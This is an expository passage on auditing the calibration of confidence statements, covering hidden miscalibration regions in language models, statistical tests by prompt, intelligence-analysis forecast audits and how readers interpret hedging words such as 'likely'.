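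Mean token confidence was 14.9% after the bare question and 73.2% after the prompt that had originally produced the answer. Switching prompts changed the difference in ECE between the two types of confidence by 0.287 on average, almost as much as the average size of that difference with the bare question (0.304). In 8 of the 20 combinations, it reversed which type looked better calibrated. The confidence interval for the change in the ECE difference excluded zero in 19 combinations. Kim and Kang did not correct for multiple comparisons, but chance alone would produce about one such interval in 20.

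Stated confidence also depended on wording. On TriviaQA, it was 11.4 points higher for the standard form of a correct answer than for another accepted form, but only 5.6 points higher for correct answers than for plausible wrong ones. Most of these tests used small open models, though the effect of the preceding text also appeared in four larger ones.

A model's rating of something other than its confidence can better predict its errors. Bhattacharyya, Khanna and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Confidence*, had twelve models rate their answers on several scales, including confidence, ability and the effort the task had taken. Effort ratings predicted errors best on tasks that needed a lot of reasoning, while ability and confidence ratings worked better on factual recall. The models, which included newer ones such as Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash, were less overoptimistic when rating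 effort than when rating confidence.

These findings make the six question sets harder to compare, because Michael and colleagues did not ask for confidence in the same way on all of them. On BoolQ, the models gave one number for their answer. On SciQ and SAT-EN, the only sets with average underconfidence, they divided 100% among four options, which may have lowered their confidence in the one they chose. The HaluEval prompt told the models that the supplied answer was their own, which may have raised their confidence. Format can't fully explain the differences between sets, since the models also divided 100% among the options on the logic puzzles and were badly overconfident there. An auditor comparing types of claim should use the same wording for each, and it should be the wording that the system's users will use.

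## Miscalibration nobody thought to look for: twelve language models on four benchmarks

Checks by type of claim, including multicalibration, only cover the types someone has listed. *Are You Sure Your LLM Is Sure?* (Dey, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) gives an example of an error that a list could easily leave out. A system states every answer with 80% confidence, and 80% of its answers are correct. All the wrong ones confuse minutes with hours. The calibration gap and the ECE are both zero, but anyone who knew about the confusion could predict every failure. The system is 80 points overconfident on the questions that trigger the confusion and 20 points underconfident on all the others.

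An auditor who had made unit conversion a stratum would find this pattern with a handful of labels. Without that stratum, she needs a way to search for it.

### What adjusting the confidences cannot repair

The usual repair for miscalibration is to remap the confidences, for example by reading every 90% as 80%. To show what this can achieve, Dey and colleagues split the Brier score into three parts. Let $m$ be the probability that a claim is true given everything the auditor has recorded about it, such as its topic and length. Let $\bar m_p$ be the share of true claims among all those with stated confidence $p$. Then

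$$\text{BS} = \underbrace{\mathbb{E}[m(1-m)]}_{\text{outcome noise}} + \underbrace{\mathbb{E}[(m-\bar m_p)^2]}_{\text{hidden by the score}} + \underbrace{\mathbb{E}[(p-\bar m_p)^2]}_{\text{mapping error}}$$

The proof writes the error $y-p$ as $(y-m)+(m-\bar m_p)+(\bar m_p-p)$ and squares it. The cross terms average to zero.

Mapping error is the calibration error from the earlier decomposition of the Brier score. The other two parts add up to outcome variance minus resolution, which that decomposition does not split further. Outcome noise is the error that would remain even if the system used all the recorded information perfectly. The middle part is the error that arises when the system states the same confidence for claims with different chances of being true.

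Suppose the system in the example had originally said 90% every time, and the auditor's records show which questions involve the conversion:

| Confidences | Outcome noise | Hidden by the score | Mapping error | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% for every answer | 0 | 0.16 | 0.01 | 0.17 |
| 80% for every answer | 0 | 0.16 | 0 | 0.16 |
| 0% for conversions, 100% for the rest | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

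Remapping 90% to 80% removes the mapping error and lowers the score from 0.17 to 0.16. Further remapping can't lower it more, because right and wrong answers have the same stated confidence. Reducing the score from 0.16 to zero requires information about the question.

Statisticians call the hidden part *grouping loss*. Perez-Lebel, Le Morvan and Varoquaux (2022), in *Beyond calibration*, illustrate it with a calibrated cancer-risk model that gives a group of patients a 60% risk. Half of the group could all have cancer, while only 20% of the other half do. The group's Brier score of 0.24 would then consist of 0.16 grouping loss and 0.08 outcome noise. *Reconfidencing LLMs from the Grouping Loss Perspective* (2024) applies the same idea to language models by comparing error rates between subgroups of answers with the same confidence.

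Nobody knows $m$ for each claim, so an auditor can't measure the hidden part exactly. Perez-Lebel and colleagues prove that dividing the claims at one confidence level into groups gives a lower bound. If the claims at 70% fall into two equal groups, with 60% true in one and 80% in the other, the hidden part is at least $0.1^2=0.01$. Each group may itself be a mixture, and dividing it further can raise the bound but not lower it, provided there are enough labels to estimate the share of true claims in each group. Wide confidence bands would inflate the bound by including differences in accuracy that the confidences already reflect, such as those between claims at 55% and 95%, so the method subtracts those differences.

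A test on a real model shows how much room for improvement a score can fail to reveal. Dey and colleagues studied the answers of Qwen2.5-3B, a small language model, to 598 mathematics problems. The model's original confidences had a Brier score of 0.213, and none of the remappings they tried brought it below 0.196. They then showed the model each question and answer again and measured the probability it gave to "True" rather than "False". After calibration, this second confidence had a Brier score of 0.155, and obtaining it added only about 0.4% to the computing time.

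Many remapping methods are also limited because they preserve the order of the confidences. The best known is *isotonic regression*, which fits a curve that never falls. If a system is right on 60% of the claims it gives 80% confidence, and on 80% of an equal number it gives 60% confidence, such a method can do no better than assign 70% to both groups. The result is calibrated, but the confidences no longer distinguish the more accurate group from the less accurate one.

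### Searching for regions of over- and underconfidence

Kobalczyk and van der Schaar (2026), in *Discovery of Hidden Miscalibration Regimes*, developed a method that looks for hidden errors without a list of groups. It estimates the calibration gap as a function of the input $x$, such as the text of a question:

$$g(x) = p(x) - P(y=1\mid x)$$

They use the opposite sign, but here a positive value again means overconfidence.

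A single outcome says little about $g(x)$, so the method averages the differences $p-y$ over similar inputs:

$$\hat g(x)=\frac{\sum_i w_i(x)\,(p_i-y_i)}{\sum_i w_i(x)}, \qquad w_i(x)=\exp\!\left(-\frac{\lVert\phi(x)-\phi(x_i)\rVert^2}{\sigma^2}\right)$$

The function $\phi$ maps each input to a point in space. Labelled claims near $\phi(x)$ get a weight close to 1, distant ones get a weight close to 0, and $\sigma$ determines how quickly the weight falls with distance.

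The result depends on which inputs $\phi$ places close together. If $\phi$ places overconfident claims near underconfident ones, their errors cancel, as they do in a reliability diagram. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar train a neural network to choose the $\phi$ that maximizes the average of $\hat g(x)^2$, which favors keeping the two kinds of error apart.

Left to itself, the network could cheat by placing every claim far from all the others. Each local average would then be the claim's own difference $p-y$. For a perfectly calibrated system that says 80% every time, the average square would be $0.8\times0.2^2+0.2\times0.8^2=0.16$, although the true gap is zero everywhere. The training objective therefore includes a penalty for small neighbourhoods:

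$$\lambda\,\frac{1}{n}\sum_i \max(0,\;20-M_i)^2$$

Here $M_i$ is the total weight of the claims around claim $i$, and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty. The penalty is zero if every $M_i$ is at least 20.

The penalty does not remove all the noise. Even with 20 full-weight neighbours at 80%, chance shifts the average by about 9 points. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar therefore choose $\sigma$ and $\lambda$ using separate validation claims. They subtract the estimated gaps from these claims' confidences and keep the settings that give the lowest Brier score. A pattern that exists only in the training labels would not improve the score on the validation claims.

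### Patterns planted in artificial data

The true gap is unknown for real claims, so Kobalczyk and van der Schaar first tested the method on artificial data. They generated 10,000 points in three clusters. The stated confidences were right in one cluster, too low in another (a stated 50% should have been 73%), and too high in the third (a stated 50% should have been 27%). The errors nearly cancelled, so the overall reliability diagram looked almost perfect.

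The method received the positions, confidences and outcomes of 8,000 points, but not the clusters or the true probabilities. On 1,000 held-out points, its estimates had a correlation of 0.95 with the true gaps.

In a harder test, the gap rose and fell in waves across the input space. The estimates were worst when the waves were both weak and close together. A neural network trained to predict $p-y$ directly, without averaging over neighbours, did well on one or two waves but failed on four or five, even when the errors were large. The local-averaging method usually did almost as well with settings chosen without knowing the true gaps as with the best settings, with a median loss in correlation of 0.008. But the loss reached 0.56 with the weakest waves, so an auditor may miss a faint pattern that the method could find with better settings.

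### Twelve models on four benchmarks

Kobalczyk and van der Schaar then applied the method to twelve *base models*, which have not yet been trained to follow instructions. The models came from the Qwen3, Ministral 3, Llama 3 and Gemma 3 families and had 1 to 14 billion parameters. Three of the benchmarks were multiple-choice tests, namely MMLU, MMLU-Pro and MedMCQA, a set of medical questions. For these, the confidence was the probability the model gave to the letter of its chosen answer. The fourth benchmark, HH-RLHF, contains pairs of chatbot responses and records which one a person preferred. Here the claim was that the person preferred the first response.

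The network received the model's internal activations after the model had processed the prompt. For each of the 48 model-benchmark pairs, the method trained on 80% of the data, validated on 10% and marked two regions in the remaining 10%. One region contained the claims with an estimated gap above 5 points, and the other contained those with an estimated gap below −5 points.

The researchers measured calibration error with a version of ECE that uses a smooth curve instead of bands. The table shows the *excess error*, which is the error in the worse of the two regions minus the error over all test claims, with 95% confidence intervals.

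| Benchmark | Models with excess error of at least 0.06 | Models whose interval reached zero | Largest excess error | Share of test claims in that region |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | 7 of 12 | 4 of 12 | 0.132 (Qwen3-8B) | 36% |
| MMLU | 6 of 12 | 1 of 12 | 0.124 (Llama 3.2 3B) | 41% |
| MMLU-Pro | 2 of 12 | 8 of 12 | 0.110 (Gemma 3 1B) | 0.7% |
| MedMCQA | 3 of 12 | 6 of 12 | 0.084 (Llama 3.2 1B) | 39% |

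In 18 of the 48 combinations, the overall figure understated the error in one region by 6 points or more. Another 19 showed no clear evidence of any excess. On MedMCQA, all three Qwen3 models and all three Gemma 3 models had an excess of at most 0.004, while the three Llama models had between 0.064 and 0.084. Some models with an excess near zero were still overconfident about equally everywhere, which an ordinary audit would have detected.

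The largest figure for MMLU-Pro is probably unreliable. The test set contained about 1,200 claims, and the region behind that figure held 0.7% of them, or about eight. Even if a perfectly calibrated system assigned a probability of 80% to each of eight claims, its measured error would average about 11 points. The other regions in the table are much larger. The paper reports that the worst region contained an average of 41% of the test claims across the 18 combinations with a large excess, but the individual sizes it lists for those combinations average about 26%.

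The datasets' existing categories would not have been enough to find these regions. Splitting HH-RLHF into its helpfulness and harmlessness parts did not reveal the errors that the search found for Qwen3-8B. On MMLU-Pro, each of the same model's regions mixed subjects, so an auditor who stratified by subject could have missed them.

Learning $\phi$ also raised the share of combinations with a positive excess, from 58% when averaging over neighbours in the model's original activations to 80% with the learned representation. Averaging over neighbours in the original activations mostly detected that the models were overconfident in general.

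### Comparing the search with one on shuffled labels

A flexible search can find a pattern in noise. To measure this risk, Kobalczyk and van der Schaar shuffled the training and validation labels, which destroyed any real connection between the inputs and the errors. They then repeated the whole search, leaving the test labels unshuffled. They did this 20 times for each of six combinations, chosen because they had shown moderate or strong hidden patterns.

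| Benchmark and model | Excess error, real labels | Average excess error, shuffled labels |
|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF, Ministral 3 14B | 0.117 | 0.000 |
| HH-RLHF, Ministral 3 3B | 0.049 | 0.000 |
| HH-RLHF, Qwen3-1.7B | 0.083 | 0.040 |
| HH-RLHF, Qwen3-8B | 0.135 | 0.063 |
| MMLU, Llama 3.2 3B | 0.124 | 0.025 |
| MedMCQA, Llama 3.2 1B | 0.084 | 0.000 |

The real labels produced a larger excess in every case, which is good evidence that these six patterns are real. But for Qwen3-8B, searches on shuffled labels produced an average excess of 0.063, above the 0.06 threshold used to count the 18 combinations. Some of the smaller effects among the other 42 combinations may therefore come from the search itself. The confidence intervals don't account for this, because they treat the regions as fixed.

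The patterns were also fairly stable. When the researchers repeated the search on the same six combinations with different random starting points, the estimated gaps had average correlations between 0.81 and 0.98.

Isotonic regression improved calibration overall, but its effect varied between the regions, and it often worsened the calibration of claims that were already well calibrated. The decomposition predicts this for errors that the score hides. Adjusting each confidence by the locally estimated gap reduced the error in both the overconfident and the underconfident regions without harming the well-calibrated claims. This correction requires the input as well as the confidence for each claim.

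The study does not establish how common hidden patterns of miscalibration are in the assistants people use. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar chose base models, partly because these have a wider range of confidences than models trained to follow instructions. In its current form, the method also requires access to a model's internal activations, and the researchers have not yet extended it to open-ended answers.

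### A test that treats prompts as the sampling unit

An auditor who suspects that a feature of the claims is linked to errors can test for it directly. Dey and colleagues designed a test that also works when a system has given several answers to each prompt. For each answer, the auditor multiplies $p-y$ by a list of features, such as a 1 or 0 for whether the question involves a conversion. She averages these products over the answers to each prompt $j$ to get a vector $a_j$. With $J$ prompts, the test statistic is

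$$U=\frac{1}{J(J-1)}\sum_{j\neq l} a_j\cdot a_l$$

The products of different prompts' vectors average to zero if the errors are unrelated to the features, and tend to be positive if claims with the same feature tend to be wrong in the same direction.

In the minutes-and-hours example, suppose one feature marks the conversion questions and another marks the rest. The conversions make up 20% of the answers and have a gap of 0.8, so the first average is $0.2\times0.8=0.16$. The other 80% have a gap of $-0.2$, so the second average is $0.8\times(-0.2)=-0.16$. The expected value of $U$ is $0.16^2+0.16^2\approx0.051$. If the only feature is the stated confidence, the two averages are added together and cancel, so the expected value is zero.

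The sum leaves out pairs of answers to the same prompt. The products for these pairs tend to be positive even if the system is calibrated, because of the dependence that the design effect measures. Including these pairs would cause false alarms. Auditing more prompts would not prevent them, because the bias shrinks only as fast as the random variation in $U$.

To test whether $U$ is larger than chance would explain, the auditor subtracts the overall average from each prompt's vector and multiplies the result by a random number from a normal distribution with mean zero, using the same number for all answers to a prompt. She recalculates $U$ many times with new random numbers and reports miscalibration if the real value exceeds 95% of the recalculated ones.

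### Which tests detect which errors

In a simulation with known errors, Dey and colleagues compared four versions of the test. The base rate for each claim was 35% or 65%, and each claim belonged to one of two equally common subgroups. To create a hidden error, they used the base rate as the stated confidence but raised the true probability in one subgroup and lowered it by the same amount in the other. To create a visible error, they left the true probabilities at the base rate and moved the stated confidences about 6 percentage points further from 50%.

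The table shows how often each test raised an alarm in 2,000 simulated audits, each with 500 prompts and one answer per prompt. The tests had a nominal false alarm rate of 5%.

| Error | Confidence and subgroup | Confidence only | Subgroup only | Learned feature |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5% | 5% | 5% | 5% |
| Hidden, 5 points | 44% | 5% | 65% | 47% |
| Hidden, 10 points | 97% | 5% | over 99% | 99% |
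| Visible, about 6 points | 56% | 68% | 5% | 61% |

The test that used only the confidence did not detect hidden errors. Even with 2,000 prompts and hidden errors of 35 points, where a stated confidence of 35% corresponded to an actual rate of 0% in one subgroup and 70% in the other, it flagged a problem only 5% of the time. The subgroup test instead missed the visible error.

The broader test used both features and could detect either kind of error, but it was less sensitive than a narrow test aimed at the kind that was present. It detected hidden errors of 5 points in 13% of audits with 100 prompts, 44% with 500 and 98% with 2,000. The learned feature came from a model that used 500 additional labelled claims to predict the errors, so the comparison understates how much labelled data the feature needs.

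Dey and colleagues ran 30 audits of real models' remapped confidences. The feature test raised an alarm for remaining errors in all 30, while a test using only the confidence did so in seven. These alarms rely on an approximation that improves with more prompts, and a more conservative test raised none.

### Answers cut off in mid-sentence

The study also used decision trees to search for groups of answers with large errors. In 300 attempts, the trees proposed only seven corrections, all of which depended on the length of the answer. One group contained 510 test answers by Qwen2.5-3B, with an average confidence of 92%, but only 1.2% of them were correct.

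The cause was the researchers' cap of 1,024 tokens per answer (tokens are the short pieces of text that a language model produces one at a time). The model had run out of space before giving its final answer. All 20 of the long answers they inspected from this group had hit the cap, while all 20 shorter answers to the same prompts had finished normally. The tree had learned to flag answers longer than 1,018 tokens, and a rule that flags answers of exactly 1,024 tokens selects almost the same ones. Once the auditor knows the rule, she can treat these answers as an ordinary stratum.

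Nobody had listed truncated answers as a category, but the search could find them because answer length was among its features. A search limited to the model's activations after reading the prompt, as in the study by Kobalczyk and van der Schaar, would detect them only to the extent that the prompt predicts a long answer. That search also has difficulty with rare failures, because it calculates the penalty within batches of 1,024 claims, and requiring a neighbour weight of 20 discourages it from isolating groups smaller than about 2% of the data. If the test flags nothing, the auditor knows only that it found no clear error connected with the features it used.

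### Confirming a pattern on fresh claims

A pattern found by a search must be confirmed on new claims, like any pattern noticed after the outcomes are known. Dey and colleagues therefore used 572 prompts to find the length rule, another 572 to test it and a further 1,435 for the final evaluation. Of the answers the rule selected, 97.0% were wrong in the first set, 99.6% in the second and 98.8% in the third.

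An error this large takes very few new labels to confirm. If the stated 92% were right, three truncated answers to different prompts would all be wrong less than one time in 1,000. Smaller errors take more labels. If a system states 80% confidence in a region but is right only 74% of the time, an auditor needs about 370 fresh, independent claims from that region to have an 80% chance of confirming the overconfidence. The rule that defines the region uses only the inputs and the system's answers, so she can apply it to unlabelled claims and label only those inside the region.

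## Turning hedged sentences into claims that can be scored: intelligence reports and AI-written biographies

The rule for truncated answers was easy to confirm because every answer came with a number and a clear verdict. Most hedged claims, however, are written in prose. The sentence "The talks will probably fail, perhaps before the summer" contains two claims, gives no percentages and leaves unclear what counts as failure. To score text like this, an auditor has to split it into claims, discard any that could never be proved false, turn words into probabilities and decide whether each claim came true, and each step can add errors.

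In *Accuracy of forecasts in strategic intelligence*, Mandel and Barnes (2014) applied these steps to reports on the Middle East and Africa that 15 analysts wrote for the Canadian government between 2005 and 2011. Audits like this are rare. According to *Tracking accuracy of strategic intelligence forecasts* (Mandel and Irwin, 2021), most intelligence organizations do not proactively track how accurate their forecasts are.

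### From 3,881 judgments to 1,514 forecasts

The reports contained 3,881 judgments, counting a judgment only once if a report repeated it. The audit scored 39% of them.

| Stage | Judgments left |
|---|---|
| All judgments | 3,881 |
| Unconditional forecasts | 2,315 |
| Forecasts with a numerical probability | 1,943 |
| Forecasts with a clear outcome | 1,562 |
| Forecasts by a single analyst, with complete data | 1,514 |

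The first step removed the most judgments. A quarter of the judgments were explanations, such as the probable cause of a past event. Another 15% were conditional forecasts of the form "if X happens, then Y is likely", which an auditor can score only if X happens. The analysts classified the judgments themselves, and their manager made the final decision.

The probabilities came from the analysts too. In the internal version of each report, they put one of nine values beside the words, such as "very unlikely [1/10]" or "almost certain [9/10]". These numbers were removed from the finished reports. About one forecast in six had no number because it used words like "could" or "might", which the unit considered too imprecise to translate. Auditors of prose rarely have such a record of what the writer meant. Dhami (2018), in *Towards an evidence-based approach to communicating uncertainty in intelligence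 analysis*, notes that Canadian analysts were reluctant to state uncertainty in numbers, partly because they found the numbers hard to calculate and worried that the numbers would mislead.

Two experts from outside the division judged the outcomes. They judged separate sets of forecasts, plus 50 in common, and agreed on 90% of those 50. They could not give a clear verdict on about one forecast in five, usually because the forecast was imprecise and the evidence was mixed.

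### Accurate but too cautious

The forecasts had a Brier score of 0.074, which is the calibration error (0.016) plus the outcome variance (0.240) minus the resolution (0.182). They explained 76% of the variance in outcomes, compared with about 20% for the best human forecasters in Philip Tetlock's study of political experts. The two groups forecast different events, so we can't tell from this comparison how much more skilled the analysts were.

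Another measure of resolution is the *area under the curve* (AUC), the probability that a randomly chosen event that happened received a higher forecast than a randomly chosen event that did not. Random guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. The analysts' forecasts had an AUC of 0.94.

The signed gap between the analysts' average forecast and the share of events that happened was less than a percentage point, because their forecasts were too close to 50%, whether above or below it, and the errors cancelled. An auditor can stop the errors from cancelling by restating each forecast as a claim about the more likely outcome, so that a 10% chance of war becomes a 90% claim that there will be no war. The calibration gap is then −7.6 points, which means the analysts were underconfident.

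If the forecasts were independent, the 99% confidence interval for this gap would extend about 1.6 points in each direction. The published interval, from −8.2 to −7.0, is narrower, apparently because it leaves out chance variation in the outcomes. Random mistakes by the outcome judges can't explain the underconfidence either, because they would make the analysts look overconfident.

Mandel and Barnes tried to correct the forecasts with a formula that pushes each probability $f$ away from 50%:

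$$t=\frac{f^{a}}{f^{a}+(1-f)^{a}}$$

The calibration error was lowest with $a=2.2$. A forecast of 75% has odds of 3, which become $3^{2.2}\approx 11.2$, or about 92%. The correction reduced the calibration error to 0.0018, which would lower the Brier score to about 0.060. The improvement might be smaller for new forecasts, because $a$ was fitted to the same forecasts used to measure it. On the unit's own nine-point scale, the correction would also turn every 90% into 100%, which would be refuted if even one of those forecasts were false.

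### Harder and more important forecasts

Experts also rated each forecast as easier or harder and as more or less important for policy. Researchers can use the importance ratings to test calibration directly on the claims that matter most.

The median underconfidence was 10.6 points for harder forecasts and 4.4 for easier ones, the reverse of the hard-easy effect. The analysts also separated events from non-events less well on the harder forecasts, with an AUC of 0.913 compared with 0.966 on the easier ones.

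Median underconfidence was 7.1 points for the more important forecasts and 4.4 for the others, with no significant difference in AUC. The analysts were therefore about equally good at telling what would happen on important matters, but they stated their forecasts more cautiously. Mandel and Barnes suggest, but did not test, that analysts are cautious because they have to defend their work to managers and sceptical readers, and that difficulty and importance both add to the caution.

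The finding about importance is less certain than the one about difficulty. Important forecasts tended to be slightly harder, though both ratings predicted underconfidence when included in the same regression. In a second regression, which modelled the outcomes directly, difficulty significantly changed the relationship between forecast and outcome, but importance did not.

A later audit supports the conclusion that the analysts' skill extended beyond minor matters. In *Geopolitical Forecasting Skill in Strategic Intelligence*, Mandel and Barnes (2017) extracted 3,622 forecasts from strategic intelligence reports and could score 2,013 of them after translating the probability words into numbers. The forecasts were again very well calibrated, but underconfident. Skill was as high for the key judgments, the most authoritative in a report, as for the forecasts overall.

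### Vague forecasts

Leaving out vague forecasts could make the analysts look better than they were. Mandel and Barnes checked this by putting the excluded forecasts back. When they included forecasts with unclear outcomes, scoring those outcomes as 0.25, 0.5 or 0.75, the Brier score rose from 0.074 to 0.090. When they instead included forecasts with words like "might", treating them as 50%, it rose to 0.097.

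Both checks are lenient. A 90% forecast gets a penalty of 0.81 if the event clearly fails to happen, but only 0.42 if the outcome counts as 0.25. A 50% forecast gets the same penalty whatever happens, so the second check can't show whether the vague forecasts misled anyone.

A stricter method is to calculate the best and worst cases. Of the 1,514 scored forecasts, 94% were on the correct side of 50%. Counting all 381 forecasts with unclear outcomes as wrong would lower this share to about 75%, and counting them all as right would raise it to about 95%.

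A vague forecast also lets its author claim success afterwards. Lehner, Michelson and Adelman (2010), in *Measuring the Forecast Accuracy of Intelligence Products*, suspect that analysts remember "may occur" as meaning more than 50% if the event happened and less than 50% if it did not. This is another reason to set the probabilities before anyone looks up the outcomes.

### What readers take "likely" to mean

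If the writer gave no numbers, the auditor has to get them from readers, who may understand the words differently from the writer. In 1961, the US Joint Chiefs of Staff thought the planned invasion of Cuba had about a 30% chance of success, but in their report to President Kennedy they described this as "a fair chance". The officer who wrote the report thought people would take this to mean "not too good", but Kennedy took it as favourable.

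Lehner and colleagues used reviewers to score ten published reports, including two US National Intelligence Estimates. One of these stated that outside actors were "not likely" to be a major driver of violence in Iraq. Five reviewers read this as a 70, 75, 80, 85 and 85% probability that outside actors would not be a major driver, and the researchers used the average, 79%. They took large disagreement between reviewers as evidence that a forecast was largely meaningless. Experts who had not seen the forecasts then judged the outcomes. One expert was certain that the Iraq forecast had proved false, and another could not answer.

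Across the ten reports, the experts could determine whether 144 forecasts came true. Of the 34 that readers judged about 80% likely, 28 came true (82%). Of the 15 they judged about 60% likely, seven came true (47%). That is two fewer than expected, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

However, readers' own beliefs may affect how they interpret a report. When people estimate the probability that a report implies, their estimates correlate strongly with their own forecasts of the event, according to *Too soon to tell if the US intelligence community prediction market is more accurate than intelligence reports*. A reader who expects a peace process to fail may see more doubt in a sentence about it than the writer intended. The audit then partly measures the readers' forecasting skill.

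Organizations try to avoid this by publishing lists that define each phrase, but the lists disagree. The table gives some of the ranges that Ho, Budescu and colleagues (2015) compared in *Improving the communication of uncertainty in climate science and intelligence analysis*. IPCC stands for the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change. The last column shows ranges the researchers derived from the answers of more than 300 American readers.

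| Phrase | US National Intelligence Council | UK Defence Intelligence | IPCC | American readers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Very likely | 80–95% | 75–85% | over 90% | 65–100% |
| Likely | 55–80% | 55–70% | over 66% | 45–65% |
| Unlikely | 20–45% | 15–20% | under 33% | 15–45% |

If 88% of the claims a system calls "very likely" are true, the system is calibrated by the American intelligence list, underconfident by the British one and overconfident by the IPCC's.

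Giving readers official definitions of probability terms doesn't ensure that they interpret the terms as intended. British and Australian readers had the IPCC's definitions available while they read sentences from its reports, but their best estimates fell within the official ranges only 27% and 25% of the time, respectively. Ranges derived from American readers by two different methods contained more of the estimates, but still only 41 to 50%.

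A range is enough for a reliability diagram, because the auditor can check whether the share of true claims falls within it, but the Brier score requires a single number. If the auditor uses 67.5%, the midpoint of the American list's range for "likely", that number may be up to 12.5 percentage points above or below what the writer meant.

### Representing disagreement between readers

An auditor can keep the whole spread of readers' interpretations instead of choosing one number. In *Retrieval-Augmented Linguistic Calibration*, Yeh, Dong and colleagues (2026) represent this spread with a *Beta distribution*, a flexible curve over the probabilities from 0 to 1. Its mean $\mu$ is the average interpretation, and its concentration $\kappa$ is higher when readers agree more closely. The curve describes interpretations of the whole sentence, because the effect of "probably" can depend on the words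 around it.

The spread matters even if the average is right. Let $r$ be one reader's interpretation of a phrase and $\bar y$ the share of claims with that phrase that are true. The average squared error across readers is

$$\mathbb{E}\bigl[(r-\bar y)^2\bigr]=(\mu-\bar y)^2+\frac{\mu(1-\mu)}{\kappa+1}$$

The first term is the error of the average interpretation, and the second is the variance between readers. If the average interpretation is 70% and 70% of the claims are true, the first term is zero. But with $\kappa=20$, the second term is 0.01, so the typical reader is still off by 10 points. With $\kappa=5$, the typical reader is off by about 19 points.

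Yeh and colleagues instead measure error by updating the Beta distribution as if the claim's outcome were one new observation, then multiplying the size of the change by $\kappa$. They call the result *Faithfulness Divergence*, and lower values are better. It is not a proper scoring rule. When readers agree closely, it is about $(1-\mu)/(2\mu)$ for a true claim and $\mu/(2(1-\mu))$ for a false one. If a claim has an 80% chance of being true, wording that readers take as 80% has an expected penalty of 0.5, while wording they take as 67% has an expected penalty of 0.4.

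The measure also penalises ambiguous wording less. If readers of the same claim still read it as 80% on average but disagreed widely ($\kappa=1$), the expected penalty would fall from 0.5 to about 0.25. An auditor who wants to reward clear and accurate wording should use the squared error instead.

This work used three small language models in place of human readers, and each model rated every response three times. The researchers compared these ratings with human ones, but ratings from three models may differ less from one another than ratings from the people who use a system, or may differ on other phrases.

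### A hundred claims about twenty people

Splitting text into claims is a separate problem. Liu, Yona and colleagues (2025), in *MetaFaith*, give the example of an answer that calls Obama "an American politician, possibly born in 1961". The answer contains two claims, and "possibly" applies only to the second. A single score for the whole sentence would not distinguish the hedged claim from the unhedged one.

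Apparent accuracy also depends on whether the auditor scores whole sentences or individual claims. If a sentence contains three independent claims that each have a 90% chance of being true, the whole sentence has only a 73% chance of being true. But an auditor who splits too finely, dividing one misreading into three claims, counts the same mistake three times.

Meyer and colleagues' trivia audit revealed errors in the answer key. In a second audit, they avoided having to split text into claims themselves by asking DeepSeek Flash for five separately checkable biographical claims about each of 20 people, with a numerical confidence for each claim. Claude Sonnet 5 then compared the claims with up to the first 30,000 characters of each person's Wikipedia article, without seeing the confidences. The researchers checked by hand the 20 claims that Sonnet had marked as contradicted, and changed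 the labels of 15.

The article supported 83 claims, contradicted five, and did not contain enough evidence to judge 12. Mean confidence was 91.9% for the supported claims and 83.0% for the contradicted ones.

Between 83% and 95% of the 100 claims are true, depending on how many of the 12 undecidable ones are. Leaving those 12 out gives 83 out of 88, or 94%, but this assumes that they are true as often as the others. That figure may be too high, because obscure details are more likely to be missing from Wikipedia and the model may also be more likely to get them wrong.

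The range is too wide to show whether the model was overconfident or underconfident overall. On the 88 decidable claims, it was underconfident by about 3 points, which could easily be chance. If its mean confidence on the other 12 was 90%, it could be anywhere from about 4 points underconfident to 8 points overconfident on all 100 claims. A larger audit would not narrow this range, because with 10,000 claims and the same 12% undecidable, accuracy could still vary by 12 points. Looking up the 12 claims in other sources would help much more.

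An auditor can also learn little from the five false claims about how confident the model is when it is wrong. One of the five had a confidence of at least 90%, which shows only that the share of the model's false claims with such high confidence is probably between 0.5% and 72%.

The confidences seemed to separate true claims from false ones, with an AUC of 0.884. But there were only five false claims, so each determines a fifth of that figure. If one of the undecidable claims were false and had a higher confidence than every supported claim, the AUC would fall to about 0.74. A false claim that the judge wrongly accepted could have a similar effect, and the researchers checked only the claims labelled "contradicted", so they would have missed such an error.

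The confidences also depend on how the question is worded. When the researchers paraphrased the question about confidence in DeepSeek's trivia answers but kept the answers fixed, the confidences changed by 8.4 points on average. That is nearly as large as the 8.9-point difference in confidence between supported and contradicted claims in the biographies.

### Matching the facts and matching the model's own confidence

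So far, we have checked whether hedges match the facts. We can also check whether they match the model's own confidence in each claim, and the two tests can give opposite results. In this invented example, 70% of the claims are true in both cases.

| Confidence readers take from the wording | Model's internal confidence | Matches the facts | Matches internal confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 95% | Yes | No |
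| 95% | 95% | No | Yes |

People who rely on the claims need the wording to match the facts. The second test helps a developer find the cause of an error. In the second row, the wording matches the model's confidence, so the problem is the confidence itself.

Liu and colleagues measured the second kind of match in 19 models, including GPT-5. A judge model split each response into claims and rated how decisively the text stated each one, from 0 to 1. To estimate internal confidence, the researchers had the model answer the same question 20 more times and calculated how consistent the new answers were with the claim. The score for a response with $N$ claims is

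$$F = 1-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N}\bigl|\text{decisiveness}_n-\text{internal confidence}_n\bigr|$$

They then averaged the scores so that every level of internal confidence counted equally. With this weighting, a model that always wrote with full decisiveness would score about 0.5.

When the models were not told to express uncertainty, they scored close to 0.5 or lower. They often expressed no doubt even when their repeated answers varied widely. A simple instruction to express uncertainty raised the score by up to 0.2, and prompts that told the models to reflect on their own confidence helped more. Methods designed to match stated confidence to accuracy sometimes made it match internal confidence less closely.

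The decisiveness ratings are approximate. On 800 longer texts, their correlation with human ratings was 0.68, so they accounted for less than half of the variation in how people perceived the wording.

Consistency between repeated answers is also an imperfect sign of knowledge. In the trivia audit by Meyer and colleagues, DeepSeek got nine questions wrong and gave the same wrong answer in all three repetitions for four of them. Sonnet did so for two of its eight errors. If these models had faithfully expressed their internal confidence, as measured by consistency, they would have stated those six wrong answers without hedging.

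## Forecasts that are settled late or never: AI answers to prediction-market questions

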